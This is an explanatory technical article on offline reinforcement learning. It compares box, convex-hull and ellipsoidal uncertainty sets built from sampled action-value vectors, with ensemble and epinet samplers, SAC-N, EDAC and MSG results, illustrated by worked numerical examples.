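# Box, Convex-Hull and Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets Built from Sampled Action-Value Vectors

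## Judging a policy by its worst plausible action values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over many steps. The agent relies on estimates of how good each action is, and where data are scarce, quite different estimates can fit the data equally well. One cautious response is to draw many plausible estimates, enclose them in a set, and rate each policy, or way of acting, by the worst estimate in the set. The set can be a box, a convex hull (all weighted averages of the samples) or an ellipsoid. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, April 2026) compared the three shapes inside a single learning algorithm.

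### States, policies and action values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the position of a car or the condition of a patient, takes an action a and collects a reward r. The environment then draws the next state s′ at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The number of actions, |A|, is finite here. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in each state, so π(s) is a list of |A| non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two actions, (0.5, 0.5) picks each with equal probability and (1, 0) always picks the first.

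The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite. It also determines how far ahead rewards matter, with an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. The Q-vector q lists the values of all actions in one state, and the policy's value in that state is the weighted average π·q, the sum over actions of π(a) times q(a).

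Under Richard Bellman's consistency rule, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the policy in the next state. Most algorithms use this rule for training by computing a Bellman target, r + γ π(s′)·q(s′), for each recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and moving the estimate of Q(s, a) towards it. The target contains the learner's own estimates at s′. Repeating the update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ each round if the learner has an exact model of the environment; otherwise, errors at s′ carry over to the estimates at s.

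### Learning from a fixed record

In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as the natural cases. In these settings, people are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and an untrained agent that experiments on patients can seriously harm them. The data come from an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, which may have taken some actions very rarely.

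Chen and colleagues use a one-step problem to show how badly this can go. The first of two actions has a mean reward of 1 and the second a mean of 0, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset holds N trials, all but one of the first action. A learner that picks the action with the higher average will choose wrongly whenever the single trial of the second action exceeds the first action's average. For large N that happens about 16% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N from 2 upwards, so more trials of the first action cannot eliminate it. The estimate of the second action is unbiased by itself, but selecting the larger average introduces bias because an estimate is more likely to be selected when it is too high. In a problem with many steps, the Bellman target then carries the inflated value back to earlier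 states.

They analyse a remedy that subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value. The penalty is √(2 log(4|A|/δ)/n), where δ is the tolerated failure probability, and it shrinks as the number of trials n grows. At δ = 0.1 it is about 3 for the action with one trial and about 0.09 for an action with a thousand. The lone trial would have to come out near 3.9 to mislead the learner, and the chance of that is below one in ten thousand. Assuming the low end of the plausible range when unsure is called the principle of pessimism. The formula needs a count of trials, but there is no useful count with neural networks and states that never recur exactly. In that setting, sampled Q-vectors can supply the plausible range instead.

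The same example shows two kinds of uncertainty. The noise in the rewards is part of the environment, and more data does not remove it. Uncertainty about the mean reward is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of data. It falls to 0.01 for the first action after ten thousand trials but stays at 1 for the second. An action value already averages over the environment's randomness, so an agent that knew its environment perfectly would have exactly one Q-vector per state for a given policy, however noisy the rewards. Disagreement among plausible Q-vectors should therefore reflect only epistemic uncertainty, although practical samplers do not always separate it from noise.

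Epistemic uncertainty can be large even when the dataset is large. Chenreddy and Delage consider a machine that wears out over ten states, whose operator either keeps it running or replaces it at a cost of 100. The most risk-seeking policy they compute replaces the machine only in the last two states, and the most risk-averse one replaces it in the last five. An operator who always follows the risk-averse policy never records what happens when a badly worn machine keeps running, and ten more years of data from that policy would not reduce this uncertainty.

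### Soft actor-critic

Chenreddy and Delage build on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). It trains a critic, which estimates action values from Bellman targets, and an actor, which is the policy. Besides reward, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest, at log |A|, when all actions are equally likely. A weight α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth, and α = 0 leaves the ordinary objective of maximizing reward. For a fixed Q-vector, the best unrestricted policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α), so a small α makes the agent nearly greedy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) later added a rule that tunes α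 during training to keep entropy near a chosen level.

Christodoulou (2019) adapted soft actor-critic to a finite list of actions in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*. The critic outputs the whole Q-vector at once, so the value of a state, including the entropy bonus, is computed exactly as π·q + αH(π) instead of estimated from one sampled action. Sets of Q-vectors require this change, because a worst case over combinations of action values makes sense only if the critic supplies all of them together. Soft actor-critic is already slightly pessimistic, since it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. SAC-N, the offline method that Chenreddy and Delage generalise, does the same with N critics.

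### The worst case and the training target

An uncertainty set U(s) is a closed and bounded set of Q-vectors that the learner treats as plausible in state s. The worst-case value of a policy in that state is

min over q in U(s) of π(s)·q,

and a worst-case Q-vector is any member of the set that attains the minimum. Closedness and boundedness ensure that at least one does.

Suppose a set contains just two action-value vectors, (10, 4) and (6, 9). A learner that averages them gets (8, 6.5) and always takes the first action, for an average value of 8 and a worst case of 6. Always taking the second action has a worst case of 4. The mixture with the highest worst case takes the first action with probability 5/9 and has a value of 7.33 under both vectors. Compared with always taking the first action, it lowers the average value by 0.67 and raises the worst case by 1.33. Mixing helps because the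 vector that is worse for one action is better for the other. Whether an uncertainty set built from these vectors preserves this benefit depends on its shape.

Chenreddy and Delage put the worst-case value into the Bellman target:

y = r + γ [ min over q in U(s′) of π(s′)·q + αH(π(s′)) ].

Here y is the training target for the estimate of Q(s, a), r is the recorded reward, and γ is the discount factor. The next state in the data is s′, π(s′) is the current policy's vector of action probabilities at s′, and q ranges over the plausible Q-vectors in U(s′). The last term is the entropy bonus with weight α, which does not affect the minimisation because it does not depend on q. If U(s′) contains a single vector, the formula is the ordinary soft actor-critic target.

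With the two vectors above, a coin-flip policy, r = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and the target is 1 + 0.99 × (7 + 0.14) = 8.07. Using the average Q-vector instead would give 8.31. This small gap compounds because each target includes the discounted shortfall of the next, so a set that is slightly too large at each step can make the values far too pessimistic. If the worst case lay 0.25 below the average in every state the agent passes through, the estimates would settle almost 25 points too low.

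The minimum in the target is taken only over q. Randomness in the next state s′ is averaged as usual, since many recorded steps from the same s and a pull the estimate towards the mean of their targets. The formula is therefore pessimistic about what the learner does not know and neutral about randomness in the environment, provided that U(s′) contains only the first kind of uncertainty. The actor is trained on the same worst case, maximising the minimum over q in U(s) of π(s)·q + αH(π(s)), averaged over the states in the dataset.

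### Uncertain values and uncertain transitions

Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning places the uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe the robust Markov decision process, in which the next-state probabilities P may lie anywhere in a set around a nominal estimate. The target becomes r + γ times the minimum of P·V over that set, where V lists the values of all states. This minimisation shifts probability towards bad next states while the state values stay fixed. Minimising over a set of Q-vectors also has a linear objective, but the action values vary and the policy's probabilities stay fixed.

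The purpose can differ as well. A designer may choose a set of transition probabilities to guard against a deployment environment that differs from the training one, and such a set should stay the same size however much data arrives, whereas a set that represents epistemic uncertainty should shrink. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, however, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use transition sets to represent epistemic uncertainty. They train several models of the environment on the offline data and, at each update, use the model that yields the lowest target.

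Transition sets have stronger theoretical guarantees. Lin and colleagues prove that their update converges and that successive policies never lower the worst-case return, whereas Chenreddy and Delage leave finite-sample guarantees for sets of Q-vectors to future work. But Q-vectors require no model of the environment, and the minimisation runs over |A| numbers instead of a distribution over next states. A Q-vector also reflects errors from every source, including the critic's approximation error. However, the worst-case Q-vectors in successive states need not all be possible in the same environment, so the resulting value may describe a series of bad outcomes that no single environment could produce. Transition sets can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that the common "rectangular" sets, which allow a separate worst case for each state and action, can be too conservative.

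### Where the three shapes come from

All three shapes come from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that studies decisions which must work for any data in a given set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) stated the general problem as minimising the largest cost over the set. Maximising a worst-case value is a problem of this kind, because it means finding the policy π with the largest t such that π·q ≥ t for every q in U(s).

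The logic of the box goes back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), in which each column of coefficients in a linear program can vary within its own convex set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observe in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that this is equivalent to setting every coefficient to its worst value at once, and they call the result extremely conservative. A box of Q-vectors behaves the same way because it gives each action its own interval and doesn't tie one action's value to another's.

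Ben-Tal and Nemirovski favoured ellipsoids and intersections of ellipsoids, mainly because a linear program with ellipsoidal uncertainty becomes a conic quadratic program, which interior-point methods can solve at large scale. Such sets also approximate many complicated convex sets well, take only a moderate amount of data to describe, and in some cases have a statistical justification. They also considered the convex hull of a finite list of scenarios, but dismissed it as "of no specific interest" because the problem remains a linear program, with one copy of the constraints per scenario. That simplicity is an attraction for sampled Q-vectors, since every sample is already a scenario.

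Chenreddy and Delage describe trade-offs between the shapes on three criteria. The first is how much computation each shape requires, which matters because training has to solve the inner minimisation for every next state in every batch. The second is how far the worst-case Q-vector changes with the policy. In the two-vector example, the worst case is (6, 9) for an agent that always takes the first action and (10, 4) for one that always takes the second. A set with one lowest point for all policies loses that distinction. The third is expressiveness, meaning how much of the sampled distribution the set can represent. Samples can be correlated across actions, fall into separate clusters or include a few extreme outliers, and a set that captures the correlations accurately may still give the outliers far too much weight.

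## Where the sampled action-value vectors come from

### One random input for all actions

The box, hull and ellipsoid are all built from sampled Q-vectors. Chenreddy and Delage write the sampler as a function q(s, a, z) with a random input z. For each vector, the learner draws a new z and evaluates the function for every action in state s, using the same z for every action. The result is the Q-vector q(s, ·, z).

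In an ensemble, z is a whole number from 1 to N that picks one of N networks, each with probability 1/N. In an epinet, z is a list of Gaussian random numbers that a single network takes as an extra input, so the number of possible samples has no limit.

Using the same z for all actions preserves the relation between their errors. In the earlier vectors, (10, 4) and (6, 9), an overestimate of one action comes with an underestimate of the other. Pairing the entries the other way gives (10, 9) and (6, 4), where both actions are too high or too low together. Each action still has the same two possible values, but a coin-flip policy is now worth 9.5 or 5 instead of 7 or 7.5. A sampler that drew a fresh z for each action would produce all four combinations in either case, so its samples would not distinguish the two.

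Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove a similar point for classifiers. A model that predicts each label well separately can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, but good joint predictions of several labels lead to near-optimal decisions in any problem of the kind they consider. In a Q-vector, the values of the different actions correspond to the labels.

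### Why networks in an ensemble disagree

The members of a standard deep ensemble have the same architecture, data and loss, and differ only in their random initial weights. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, rely on a known formula for extremely wide networks to work out what remains of these differences after training. If a network fits targets Y at the recorded state-action pairs X, its value at any pair x is

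Q(x) = Q₀(x) + k(x)·(Y − Q₀(X)),

where Q₀ is the untrained network and k(x) lists how strongly each recorded pair influences x. At a recorded pair the initial values cancel and every network outputs the target. Where the recorded pairs have little influence, each network keeps most of its random initial value. Disagreement is therefore a sign of missing data, although its size there depends on how the designer scaled the initial weights.

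The formula also implies that, in the earlier two-action problem, every member of an ensemble trained this way would fit the reward from the single trial of the second action exactly. The members would then agree on that action's value as closely as if the reward were the average of a thousand trials. To represent the uncertainty properly, the networks must also be trained on different data.

### How an epinet produces samples

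Osband and colleagues designed the epinet as a small add-on that spares the learner from training many networks. In the version that Chenreddy and Delage use, a sampled action value has three parts:

q(s, a, z) = μ(s, a) + σᴸ(ψ(s), a, z) + σᴾ(ψ(s), a, z).

The mean network μ is an ordinary critic, and ψ(s) is its internal representation of the state, typically the values in its last hidden layer. The learned head σᴸ is trained, and in Osband and colleagues' design its outputs start close to zero. The prior head σᴾ is a network with fixed random weights. Only the two heads depend on z, so the large mean network runs only once per state, however many samples are drawn. In one variant, Chenreddy and Delage make both heads linear in z, which gives the ellipsoid in closed form.

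Training adds artificial noise to the targets. The learner attaches to each recorded step a random vector c of length one, with as many entries as z, and minimises the average of

(q(s, a, z) − y − σ̄ c·z)²

over recorded steps and random draws of z, plus a penalty on large weights. Here y is the Bellman target and σ̄ sets the size of the noise. For a given step, c·z is a standard normal random number, so each z shifts the target by an amount of typical size σ̄. The same z always shifts the same step by the same amount. In effect, every z trains on its own noisy copy of the dataset, a form of the statistical bootstrap.

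If n steps record the same action in the same state, their shifts partly cancel. Ignoring the weight penalty, the best fit for each z is the average target plus σ̄ times c̄·z, where c̄ is the average of the n vectors c. The spread of this fit across z is about σ̄/√n. With σ̄ = 1, the spread is 1 after one trial and 0.01 after ten thousand, matching the uncertainty about the mean reward in the two-action problem. An epinet that fits its targets well can therefore distinguish an action tried once from one tried many times.

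In well-covered states, the learned head can cancel most of the prior head's variation. In an unvisited state it has no targets to fit, so unless it generalises from other states, the prior's variation remains and the samples stay far apart. The scale of σᴾ determines how far apart they are, and Osband and colleagues consider the design of the prior essential for good performance. The prior also determines how the action values in such a state vary together. A hull or an ellipsoid will reproduce these correlations, even though they come from the designer's choice of random network rather than from data.

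Osband and colleagues prove that if a linear function with Gaussian noise generated the data, and the epinet is linear too, its samples approach the exact Bayesian posterior as z gets more entries. The proof treats the targets as given, with independent noise, but Bellman targets depend on the learner's own estimates, so the result does not carry over directly. Their main experiments are on classification. On the image benchmark ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks.

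### Collapse to a single point

ERSAC, Chenreddy and Delage's algorithm, computes one target y for each recorded step and uses it for every z. Without the added noise, the expected loss for a step has two parts:

average of (q(s, a, z) − y)² = (average of q(s, a, z) − y)² + variance of q(s, a, z).

The loss penalises spread in the samples even when their average equals the target. For a target of 8, samples of 6 and 10 give a loss of 4, while two samples of 8 give a loss of 0. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge in a footnote that, without further regularisation, the loss may have a degenerate solution in which the distribution shrinks to the average target. All three sets would then be the same single point, and the learner would no longer be pessimistic.

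The footnote lists three remedies: early stopping, constraints on the entropy of the sampled distribution, and regularisation based on a prior. Early stopping keeps some of the initial disagreement, but how much depends on when training ends. An entropy constraint forces the samples to stay spread out. The epinet has a fixed prior, and its noisy targets also help, because a sampler whose output did not depend on z would no longer minimise the loss. The description of the tabular experiments mentions no specific safeguard for the plain ensembles, so their spread probably comes from the random initial weights.

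Another option is to penalise similarity between networks, as An, Moon and colleagues did in 2021 with EDAC, a variant of SAC-N. Chenreddy and Delage describe a version for a finite list of actions. For each network, it subtracts the recorded action's value from every action's value, and the penalty is the cosine similarity between the networks' lists of differences. Two networks whose Q-vectors differ only by a constant have the maximum similarity of 1, so the penalty encourages networks to differ in the relative values they assign to actions. This keeps the networks' estimates different, but the penalty's weight influences how much they differ, whether or not data are scarce.

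### Shared and independent targets

A shared target causes a second problem, even if the samples never collapse. Suppose two networks estimate the next state's value as 6 and 10, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. If each network uses its own estimate, the targets are 6.94 and 10.9, and the uncertainty about the next state carries over to the current one. A shared worst-case target is 6.94 for both. The estimate for the current state is then low, but nothing in the target makes the two networks' estimates differ.

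Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse the two procedures for one pessimistic estimate, the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. In both procedures the learner subtracts the standard deviation after training, and with a shared target it also does so inside every target. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights, a fixed deterministic policy and an environment without terminal states. The networks fit their current targets fully in each round.

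Let the matrix C record how strongly each recorded pair (s, a) influences the prediction for each next pair (s′, π(s′)), and let R list the recorded rewards. The matrix B = 1 + γC + … + γᵗCᵗ sums the effect of repeated backups. Finally, e is the error that a network's initial weights leave at the next pairs after a single fit. Apart from a term that vanishes as training continues, the pessimistic estimates are

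independent targets: BCR − √E[(Be)²]

shared target: BCR − B√E[e²],

where E averages over initial weights, and squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The result requires γ‖C‖ to be below 1, since the values may otherwise diverge.

With independent targets, the learner backs up each network's errors and then takes the spread, whereas with a shared target it takes the spread first and backs that up. The independent penalty never raises an estimate, because a spread cannot be negative. The shared penalty can raise one, because it multiplies the spread by B, which can have negative entries. These entries arise because, in regression, a higher target at one point can lower the prediction at another.

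Sharing a target can make the penalty too small or too large, as an example with two next pairs shows. Let γC have rows (0, −0.8) and (0, 0.5), which satisfies the condition. After many backups, the error at the first pair is its own initial error minus 1.6 times that of the second. If the two errors are unrelated and each has standard deviation 1, the independent penalty is √(1 + 1.6²) = 1.89. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the estimate, which is meant to be pessimistic, rises by 0.6. With +0.8 in place of −0.8, the shared penalty would be 2.6, which is too large because it doesn't account for the chance that unrelated errors cancel.

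To check how easily a bonus arises, Ghasemipour and colleagues then generated random datasets of five episodes with five steps each, using 30-dimensional states and actions, linear value functions and γ = 0.5. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one next pair. They excluded runs that broke the condition on γ‖C‖ but did not report how many, so the share among valid runs is at least 22%. The problems are deliberately artificial, with 25 recorded steps for 60 input dimensions. Also, a bonus at one pair does not make the estimates optimistic on average.

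Shared targets also looked fine in another of their toy problems, where an agent moves steadily to the right along a line and there is no data for the middle stretch. Independent networks showed high uncertainty at positions from which the agent would still cross the gap and low uncertainty beyond it, as they should. Shared targets gave a seemingly good approximation to the lower end of the independent networks' range. The infinite-width theory fitted less well here, since the pattern of uncertainty faded as networks with the theory's parameterisation grew wider. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the fading to such networks not learning features from data.

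### MSG and what it implies for ERSAC

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) trains N critics with entirely separate targets. The actor then maximises the critics' average value minus a multiple of their standard deviation, with a multiplier of 4 or 8 in most experiments. An optional extra term raises the values of recorded actions and lowers those of the policy's own actions. This term helps when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour, because an ensemble has little basis for telling good actions from bad ones if the data contain no bad ones.

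The largest gains came on the antmaze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. The recordings follow arbitrary paths, so the learner has to join pieces of different paths. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier result that Ghasemipour and colleagues cite. Versions with a shared target, either the minimum or the mean minus a spread, failed completely on the antmaze tasks with both 4 and 64 networks, although they differ from MSG by only two lines of code.

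On easier locomotion tasks, four networks trained on a shared minimum target matched MSG, while four trained on a shared mean minus a spread did worse than a single network. With 64 networks, performance with the shared minimum dropped markedly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed stable.

ERSAC uses a shared target with every set. The ellipsoid is closest to the case the theorem covers, because its worst-case value is the policy's average value minus a multiple of that value's standard deviation. A constant multiplier changes the size of the penalty but not its sign, so the ellipsoid could in principle have the same unwanted bonus. The box and the hull use minimums, which the theorem does not cover, but the box target is the shared minimum that failed in the mazes.

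The theorem rules out a general argument that a worst case inside the target must produce a lower bound. It does not show that ERSAC overestimates values on any particular task, because ERSAC's networks are finite, its policy is random and changes during training, and the radius of a sample-based ellipsoid varies from state to state.

The shared target probably matters more for what the sets can represent. Suppose two actions lead to the same poorly understood state. If each network has its own target, a network that overestimates that state also overestimates both actions, so their errors are strongly correlated. This correlation disappears with a shared target because every network learns the same two numbers. Hulls and ellipsoids are attractive because they preserve correlations, but ERSAC's training rule removes one of the main reasons action values are correlated. The shapes don't require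 a shared target. A learner could train its critics independently, as in MSG, and build a set only when it updates the actor, but none of the variants that Chenreddy and Delage test does so.

### Cheaper substitutes for separate networks

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ways to avoid N separate networks:

- A multi-head network has one shared body and a separate output for each member.
- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes N copies of the input at once and returns N predictions.
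- In a batch ensemble, all members share the same weight matrices, and each rescales them with its own small vectors.

All three computationally efficient methods used independent targets within MSG. They were competitive with other algorithms on the locomotion tasks, where batch ensembles did best of the three. In the mazes, they failed for most settings, with both 4 and 64 members.

The epinet did much better in Chenreddy and Delage's experiments, where its scores were close to the ensemble's. LunarLander is a simulated landing task with scores normalised so that 100 corresponds to a reference policy. With 1,000 recorded steps, the ellipsoid scored 97 whether its samples came from an ensemble or an epinet. With 100,000 steps, it scored 104 with the ensemble, and 107 and 106 with two versions of the epinet. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it scored 79 with the ensemble, and 79 and 77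 with the epinet, using 1,000 steps.

These findings are compatible. The epinet was not among the three substitutes that failed, and LunarLander and CartPole do not require the long chains of inference that the mazes do. The baselines also differ. The ensemble in ERSAC has separate networks but a shared target, so it lacks the independent propagation of uncertainty that distinguishes MSG and is easier to match than MSG. It remains unknown whether an epinet would perform well in a maze with independent targets.

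Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026; journal version 2024) report a more successful shared-weight ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*. As in a batch ensemble, each member multiplies a common weight matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix built from its own two vectors. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs 65,536 shared weights and only 512 more per member. The method averaged 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 71.2 for EDAC with ten networks, but it was not tested on the mazes. It also changes how the actor learns and was not run with separate networks, so the sampler's contribution is unclear.

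Their method uses a shared minimum, and small changes in pessimism can compound through the shared target. On one dataset, the method was extremely sensitive to the number of members. With 10 members, it scored 112.8 and the average value estimate was 373. With 15, the score fell to 23 and the estimate to minus 5 million, and with 20, they fell to 0.4 and minus 2 trillion. With only 2 members, the estimate instead rose to 300 billion.

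*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) uses a single network instead of an ensemble. The network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network, with a training rule that takes later states into account. In the limit of infinite width, its squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independent value functions, and the method performed as well as large ensembles in multi-task offline problems. It could therefore replace the independent networks in MSG with less computation. It is less useful for building uncertainty sets, because a variance for each action gives the width of a box but not the covariance for an ellipsoid or the points for a hull.

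Subtracting the spread inside the target remains common. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics on one shared target of this kind, and *UNIQ* (2026) subtracts a multiple of ensemble disagreement from the value of the next state. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that diversity can collapse when critics share targets, and tries independent ensembles of four critics instead.

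Better priors and networks that need less compute have not solved the problem either. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds that current methods, which mostly rely on ensembles with or without fixed priors, are still brittle across environments. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of estimating uncertainty and propagating it from state to state. The paper studies agents that explore, but an offline learner also needs both steps before it can build a set. A box, hull or ellipsoid can lose information from the samples and cannot recover what the sampler missed. If the samples all give the same wrong value, a set built around them will exclude the true value, however carefully it is shaped.

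## The box and the convex hull

### Building the box

Let q₁, …, q_N be the Q-vectors that the sampler produces in one state, so that qᵢ(a) is the i-th sampled value of action a. The box set gives each action the interval from its lowest sampled value to its highest:

U_box = { q : minᵢ qᵢ(a) ≤ q(a) ≤ maxᵢ qᵢ(a) for every action a }.

In the smallest box that contains the sampled vectors (10, 4) and (6, 9), the first entry ranges from 6 to 10 and the second from 4 to 9. The box also contains (6, 4) and (10, 9), which pair values from different samples.

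Minimising π·q over a box splits into a separate problem for each action, because the limits on one entry do not depend on the others. No probability π(a) is negative, so lowering an entry either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The corner with every entry at the bottom of its interval therefore attains the minimum:

min over q in U_box of π·q = Σ π(a) minᵢ qᵢ(a).

In the example, this corner is (6, 4). A coin-flip policy has a worst-case value of 5, although it is worth 7 under one sample and 7.5 under the other. The upper ends of the intervals do not affect the worst-case value, so it would still be 5 if the 10 were replaced with a 20.

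Chenreddy and Delage also define the box for the sampler's whole distribution, as the range that each action's value stays within with probability one. For an ensemble of N networks, this is the same as the box built from the N samples. For an epinet whose output is linear in its Gaussian input, the range is infinite in both directions for any action whose sampled value varies. The box is then finite only if it is built from a finite number of draws, and it tends to widen as the learner draws more.

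### Why the box reproduces SAC-N

Soft actor-critic's minimum of two critics comes from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced it as clipped double Q-learning to limit overestimation. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, raised the number from two to N for offline data and named the result SAC-N. For each recorded step, SAC-N draws a next action a′ from the policy at s′ and computes

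y(a′) = r + γ [ minᵢ qᵢ(a′) − α log π(a′) ],

where the action values and probabilities are those at s′. Every critic then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards this target. Chenreddy and Delage prove that, for a finite list of actions, ERSAC with a box set trains its critics and actor in the same way.

The proof starts by averaging y(a′) over the next action. The average of minᵢ qᵢ(a′) is Σ π(a) minᵢ qᵢ(a), the worst-case value over the box, and the average of −log π(a′) is the entropy H(π). ERSAC's box target, y_box, is therefore the average of the SAC-N targets.

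The two critic losses still look different, because ERSAC squares the distance to the average target while SAC-N averages the squared distances to the individual targets. For any fixed estimate x,

average of (x − y(a′))² = (x − y_box)² + variance of y(a′).

The identity applies because the critic's estimate for the recorded action does not depend on which a′ the algorithm draws. ERSAC's loss is therefore the SAC-N loss minus the variance of the target, averaged over the recorded steps. The targets come from target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critics. These copies stay fixed during a gradient step on the critics, so the variance is constant and both losses have the same gradient.

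Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9, there is no entropy term, and the policy chooses each of two actions with equal probability. If the box's corner is (6, 4), the SAC-N target is 6.4 or 4.6 with equal probability, and the ERSAC box target is 5.5. If a critic's estimate is 7, the average SAC-N loss is 3.06 and the ERSAC loss is 2.25. If the estimate is 6, the losses are 1.06 and 0.25. The difference is 0.81 in both cases, which is the variance of the two SAC-N targets. It changes as the policy and target networks change during training, but it never affects the direction of an update.

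The match is closer than the proof suggests, because An and colleagues write the SAC-N objective with the average over next actions inside the target, which removes the constant. Their algorithm draws a single action because the actions in their tasks are continuous. The actor needs no such adjustment, since SAC-N maximises the average of minᵢ qᵢ(a) − α log π(a) over the policy's own actions, which equals the worst-case value over the box plus αH(π).

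The equivalence shows that SAC-N treats every action's value as if it could be at its worst at the same time, because the target for a single state can combine values from as many as |A| different networks. The minimum can be too pessimistic even with two critics. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) found that it pushed value estimates below the true values on the Atari game Frostbite, and proposed averaging the two critics instead. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses the mean for discrete actions but keeps the minimum for continuous ones. On Frostbite, however, part of the harm came from poor exploration, which is not a concern for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset.

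### How strong the penalty is

An and colleagues explain the success of SAC-N with a formula for the expected minimum. If the N values of an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately

m − c_N σ, with c_N = Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. The penalty c_N is about 1.56 standard deviations for 10 networks, 2.51 for 100 and 3.03 for 500. Going from 10 networks to 500 only about doubles the penalty.

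In this approximation, the minimum acts like a lower confidence bound that penalises an action in proportion to the networks' disagreement about it. An and colleagues checked this with ten networks on data from halfcheetah, a simulated running robot. Throughout training, the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions from the behaviour policy, and adding networks increased this difference.

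They then tested SAC-N on 18 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC-N averaged 84.5. Ordinary soft actor-critic, with two critics, averaged 16.2, and CQL, an earlier method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, averaged 73.7. Ten critics were enough for halfcheetah, but hopper, a one-legged robot, needed 200 to 500. Training with 500 critics took about twice as long per epoch as with two and used 5.1 GB of graphics memory instead of 1.3 GB.

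### Getting by with fewer networks

An and colleagues attributed the need for large ensembles to critics being too similar near the data. In these tasks an action is a list of real numbers, so each critic has a gradient gᵢ of its estimate with respect to the action. Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action. A short step of length k in a direction w then changes the i-th estimate by about k(w·gᵢ), so the variance across critics is about k² times the variance of w·gᵢ. If the gradients are almost parallel, this variance is tiny in at least one direction. Taking the minimum of the N estimates then barely penalises unfamiliar actions in that direction unless N is very large.

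They prove that if gradients have length one and every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, some direction has a variance of at most k²ε(N−1)/(Nd), where d is the number of entries in an action.

Their remedy is EDAC's similarity penalty, which in these tasks compares the networks' gradients at the recorded actions. EDAC needed at most 50 networks on the locomotion tasks, and its average score of 85.2 was slightly higher than SAC-N's.

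An and colleagues tried to force the networks' values apart with a term that rewarded variance in the estimates for recorded actions, but this did not work. On expert data from the two-legged walker2d robot, the return was between 20 and 511 depending on the term's weight, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the highest weight, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones. With EDAC, the figures were 1.2 and 10.5. A useful box is therefore narrow for familiar actions and wide for unfamiliar ones. Widening every interval mostly lowers all the values.

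*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) reduced the largest ensemble from 500 networks to 50 without a diversity term, by training on batches of 10,000 steps instead of 256 and raising the learning rate about sixfold. The method averaged 93.4 over nine datasets, the same as EDAC, while SAC-N averaged 92.6. During training, the networks' disagreement about recorded actions levels off, but their disagreement about random actions keeps growing for a long time. Larger batches speed this up. On two datasets, SAC-N with the same number of networks and the usual batch size reached a similar ratio between the two kinds of disagreement, but only much later, in a run of 10 million updates instead of 1 million.

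The same dataset and number of networks can produce a narrow or a wide interval for an unfamiliar action, depending on the batch size and on when training stops. This makes it harder to interpret the box as a set of values that are plausible given the data.

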